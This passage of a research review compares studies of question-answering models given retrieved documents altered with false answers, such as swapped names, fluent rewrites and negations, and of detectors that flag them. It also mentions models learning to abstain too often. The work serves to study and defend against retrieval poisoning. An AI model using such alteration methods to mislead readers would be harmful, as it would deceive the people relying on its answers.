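Such training can also make a model abstain too often. The model in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) learned to abstain on very hard mathematics problems that have answers but are beyond its ability. AbstentionBench labels every question answerable or unanswerable, so it has no separate category for such problems. A user might still prefer an abstention to a wrong solution.

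*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) is better designed to separate the two kinds of error. Each of its 194 multiple-choice questions on Arctic science has two versions, both with an option to abstain. One version includes the correct answer, and the other replaces it with a wrong one. The question and the other options stay the same, so any change in how often a model abstains must come from the missing answer or from chance. Eight models answered each version three times, which reduces the role of chance.

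### Swapped names and the pull of memory

A passage with a swapped fact still appears to answer the question. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used such swaps to test whether a model answers from the passage or from what it learned in training. One passage says that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. Their program replaces every "Germany" with "Taiwan", so when the model is asked whom the US fought in World War I, the expected answer becomes "Taiwan".

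They tested only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. If $p_o$ is the share of altered passages for which it still gives the original answer, and $p_s$ the share for which it gives the substitute, the memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The memorization ratio excludes answers that match neither the original nor the substitute, and such answers were common. A T5 model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute much more than half the time. Its ratio was 27.1% on development questions whose answers also appeared in the training data, but 1.5% on questions with unfamiliar answers. For familiar answers, the ratio rose from below 15% to at least 50% as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

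RoBERTa must select a span from the passage, and the swap had removed the original answer, so the model almost never gave it. But it still chose something other than the substitute at least 15% of the time. The swap therefore disrupted its reading even though it could not answer from memory.

This test counts giving the original answer as overstability. But a reader who knows some history might refuse to answer "Taiwan" after noticing that the passage is wrong, so the score doesn't distinguish a model that ignored the passage from one that read it and disbelieved it.

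Two results from Longpre and colleagues suggest that the models detected some swaps. T5 was less confident on the altered passage than on the original for 74% of training questions and 64% of development questions with unfamiliar answers. If the swaps had no effect, these figures would be about 50%. T5 was also more likely to answer from memory when the substitute was absurd. When a name replaced a number or date, the memorization ratio was at least 83% on familiar material.

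These absurd swaps are a nearly fair test of detectability because only the plausibility of the replacement changes, while the question and the rest of the passage stay the same. Human graders found 84% of same-type swaps fluent, but only 16% of swaps between types. Because the result concerns obvious nonsense, it does not show that a model can detect a plausible replacement name.

Longpre and colleagues wanted models to rely on the passage, so they added altered passages to T5's training data with the substituted answers marked as correct. The memorization ratio on familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%, and exact match on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9 to 40.0. This training makes a model a better reader by their standard, but it also teaches the model to repeat false statements from altered documents.

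### Swaps compared with fluent false passages

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that language models resist swapped passages because the swaps are incoherent. They first had each model answer a question from memory and write a supporting passage. They then made false passages in two ways, either by having a program replace the answer in the model's passage with a random name of the same type or by having ChatGPT write a new passage supporting a false answer. Finally, they gave the model a false passage and had it choose between its original answer, the false answer and "Uncertain".

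With the swapped passages, the models tended to keep their remembered answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. For example, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." when given a passage saying that London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument. With the generated passages, the models usually gave the false answer. When given two such passages, GPT-4 had a memorization ratio of 8.9% on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, compared with 3.7% for ChatGPT and 3.0% for Llama-2-70B. These three models chose "Uncertain" less than 1% of the time.

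The contrast fits the view that word-level swaps are easier to detect than fluent text, but the two kinds of passage also differ in content. A swapped passage keeps every other fact from the model's original, and some of those facts point to the old answer. For example, a mention of the Washington Monument is a clue to the original capital even if the sentence reads smoothly. ChatGPT's new passages had no such clues. One that named Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France also placed the royal palace there.

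In another of Xie and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4's memorization ratio rose above 60% when it saw one passage supporting its memory and one supporting the false answer. A swapped passage contains both kinds of evidence, so the models could have kept their answers because of the supporting facts, without noticing any awkward wording. The generated passages also had to pass an automatic check that they supported the false answer. A fairer comparison would have a language model smooth the wording of a swapped passage without changing any of its facts.

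Xie and colleagues also tested whether models notice missing answers by giving them only irrelevant passages. ChatGPT chose "Uncertain" 72.0% of the time with one such passage and 83.5% with three. Llama-2-7B did so about 1% of the time and usually chose an answer suggested by the irrelevant text. ChatGPT, at least, was much better at detecting that a passage lacked the answer than at detecting a false answer in a fluent passage.

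### A discriminator for altered documents

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, measured detection directly by asking which documents someone had altered. Their main reader, FiD, encodes each of five retrieved documents separately with the question, then writes one answer using all of them. They added a discriminator, a single layer that takes the encoding of each document and predicts whether it is altered. They trained the reader and discriminator together by minimising

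$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + L_{\text{label}} + L_{\text{contrast}}$$

The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises wrong labels for individual documents. The third trains the discriminator to separate altered documents from original ones within the same set.

Some altered documents were Longpre-style swaps. GPT-4 rewrote the others, a set called MACNoise, so that they no longer supported the correct answer. The next table covers tests in which a quarter of the documents were altered. F1 here combines precision and recall over documents, not words.

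| Detector | Altered documents | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained discriminator | Swapped names | 95.8 | 64.8 | 77.3 |
| Trained discriminator | GPT-4 rewrites | 96.6 | 63.1 | 76.4 |
| Prompted GPT-3.5 | Swapped names | 32.3 | 51.0 | 39.6 |
| Prompted GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 rewrites | 26.1 | 49.9 | 34.3 |

Flagging documents at random would give a precision of about 25%, so GPT-3.5 was barely better than chance on the fluent rewrites and only slightly better on the swaps. The trained discriminator did equally well on both, but Hong and colleagues had trained one version on swaps and another on rewrites by GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the 2018 comparison of unanswerable questions, crowdsourced questions remained much harder even after such matched training. One possible reason for the difference is that programs made both kinds of alteration here, so both may contain regularities that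 a detector can learn.

The effect on answers was also mixed. With no altered documents, FiD had an exact match score of 62.5 and GPT-3.5 had 50.4. When 35% of the documents were altered, FiD fell to 28.1 with swaps and 28.5 with rewrites, while GPT-3.5 fell to 22.7 and 16.0. The fluent rewrites lowered the score of GPT-3.5, the prompted model, more than swaps did, but not that of FiD, the trained reader.

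Hong and colleagues had expected swaps to leave visible mismatches. In one document, the program renamed the founder of Victoria's Secret from Roy Raymond to Patrick Denham but left his wife's name as Gaye Raymond. In a manual check, they found such mismatches in 27.5% of swapped documents and in none of the rewrites. But the discriminator detected 64.8% of the swapped documents, so mismatches can explain less than half of its detections, even if it detected every document that had one. It judges each document separately, so it cannot have found the rest by comparing documents. It may have used true facts stored in the encoder, or subtler traces of the swap.

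This study comes closer than Xie and colleagues' to holding content constant. Its tests of answer accuracy used the same questions for both kinds of alteration, which both started from retrieved documents. But GPT-4 could also add sentences, deny the old answer or rewrite most of a document. In the manual sample, only 24% of its changes were plain replacements that fitted their context. The scores cover all of GPT-4's rewrites together, so they do not isolate the effect of smoother wording.

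The discriminator also needed training on both kinds of document to handle both, Hong and colleagues concluded. Reading-comprehension models trained on AddSent were similarly limited to the kind of examples they had seen, as shown when the distractor's position and the fake answers changed.

### Sieve and Sage

Won and colleagues' system puts a detector in front of the language model. A small classifier, the Sieve, reads the question and all five documents and rejects the whole set if it judges any of them misleading. Otherwise, a language model called the Sage answers or abstains. To test it, they built three kinds of misleading document:

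- A conflicting document replaces the correct answer, for example by calling Taipei 101 the tallest building in the world.
- A negated document keeps the correct answer but denies the claim, for example by stating that the Burj Khalifa is not the tallest.
- An adversarial document changes both the answer and the subject, so like an AddSent distractor it does not contradict the correct answer.

To make new documents, they had a language model expand an altered sentence to the length of a normal document, which makes these more fluent than Longpre-style swaps. They then changed one document in each answerable set and measured how often an untuned language model gave the correct answer:

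| Questions | Original set | Conflicting | Negated | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with Wikipedia (327) | 32.4% | 24.5% | 54.7% | 30.0% |
| WebQ (264) | 24.2% | 20.5% | 46.2% | 22.4% |
| MedQA (57) | 35.1% | 22.8% | 49.1% | 24.6% |

A conflicting document lowered accuracy on these sets by 4 to 12 points. A negated document raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points, because it repeats the correct answer while denying it. Won and colleagues took this as a sign that the model relies on matching words and memory, which would lead it to treat a denial as another mention of the answer.

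The questions and the other four documents stay the same across each row, so this is a fair comparison of different falsehoods. It does not test whether swaps are easier to detect than fluent text, because the documents differ in what they claim as well as in how they were made.

Untuned models abstained on only 1% to 12% of the misleading sets across the five groups of questions in the earlier abstention table. The highest rate, on AstroQA, was below the 17% for answerable sets, so even there the models showed no sign of detecting the problem. But each misleading set still contained a document with the correct answer. A model that found this answer would be marked wrong for not abstaining, although it would be marked right in a distractor test.

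The Sieve did much better. Won and colleagues first trained it on 418 answerable and 396 conflicting sets from Natural Questions, then adapted it with a small number of specialist examples. These are its results on MedQA:

| Specialist training | Answerable sets passed | Conflicting sets rejected | Negated sets rejected | Adversarial sets rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 50.0% | 63.2% | 62.7% |
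| Medicine (MedQA) | 96.0% | 75.8% | 88.6% | 63.0% |
| Astronomy (AstroQA) | 92.2% | 80.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 95.7% | 75.7% | 92.5% | 95.7% |

After the Sieve rejects a set of five documents, it can look for the document that caused the rejection by removing each one in turn and checking the remaining four. On 113 rejected sets from Natural Questions, passing the cleaned set to the Sage raised accuracy from 24.7% to 86.7%.

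Won and colleagues concluded that the Sieve had learned to detect inconsistencies, since it generalised to negated and adversarial documents without training on them. But the adversarial documents contain no contradictions. Oddly, training on astronomy also worked better for medical questions than training on medicine. A simpler explanation is that the Sieve learned to recognise machine-written text. In both subjects, the genuine documents were scientific abstracts, while a language model had written the misleading ones. Adding truthful documents by the same language model to the answerable sets would test this. If the Sieve rejected those too, it would be detecting who wrote a document rather than whether it was misleading.
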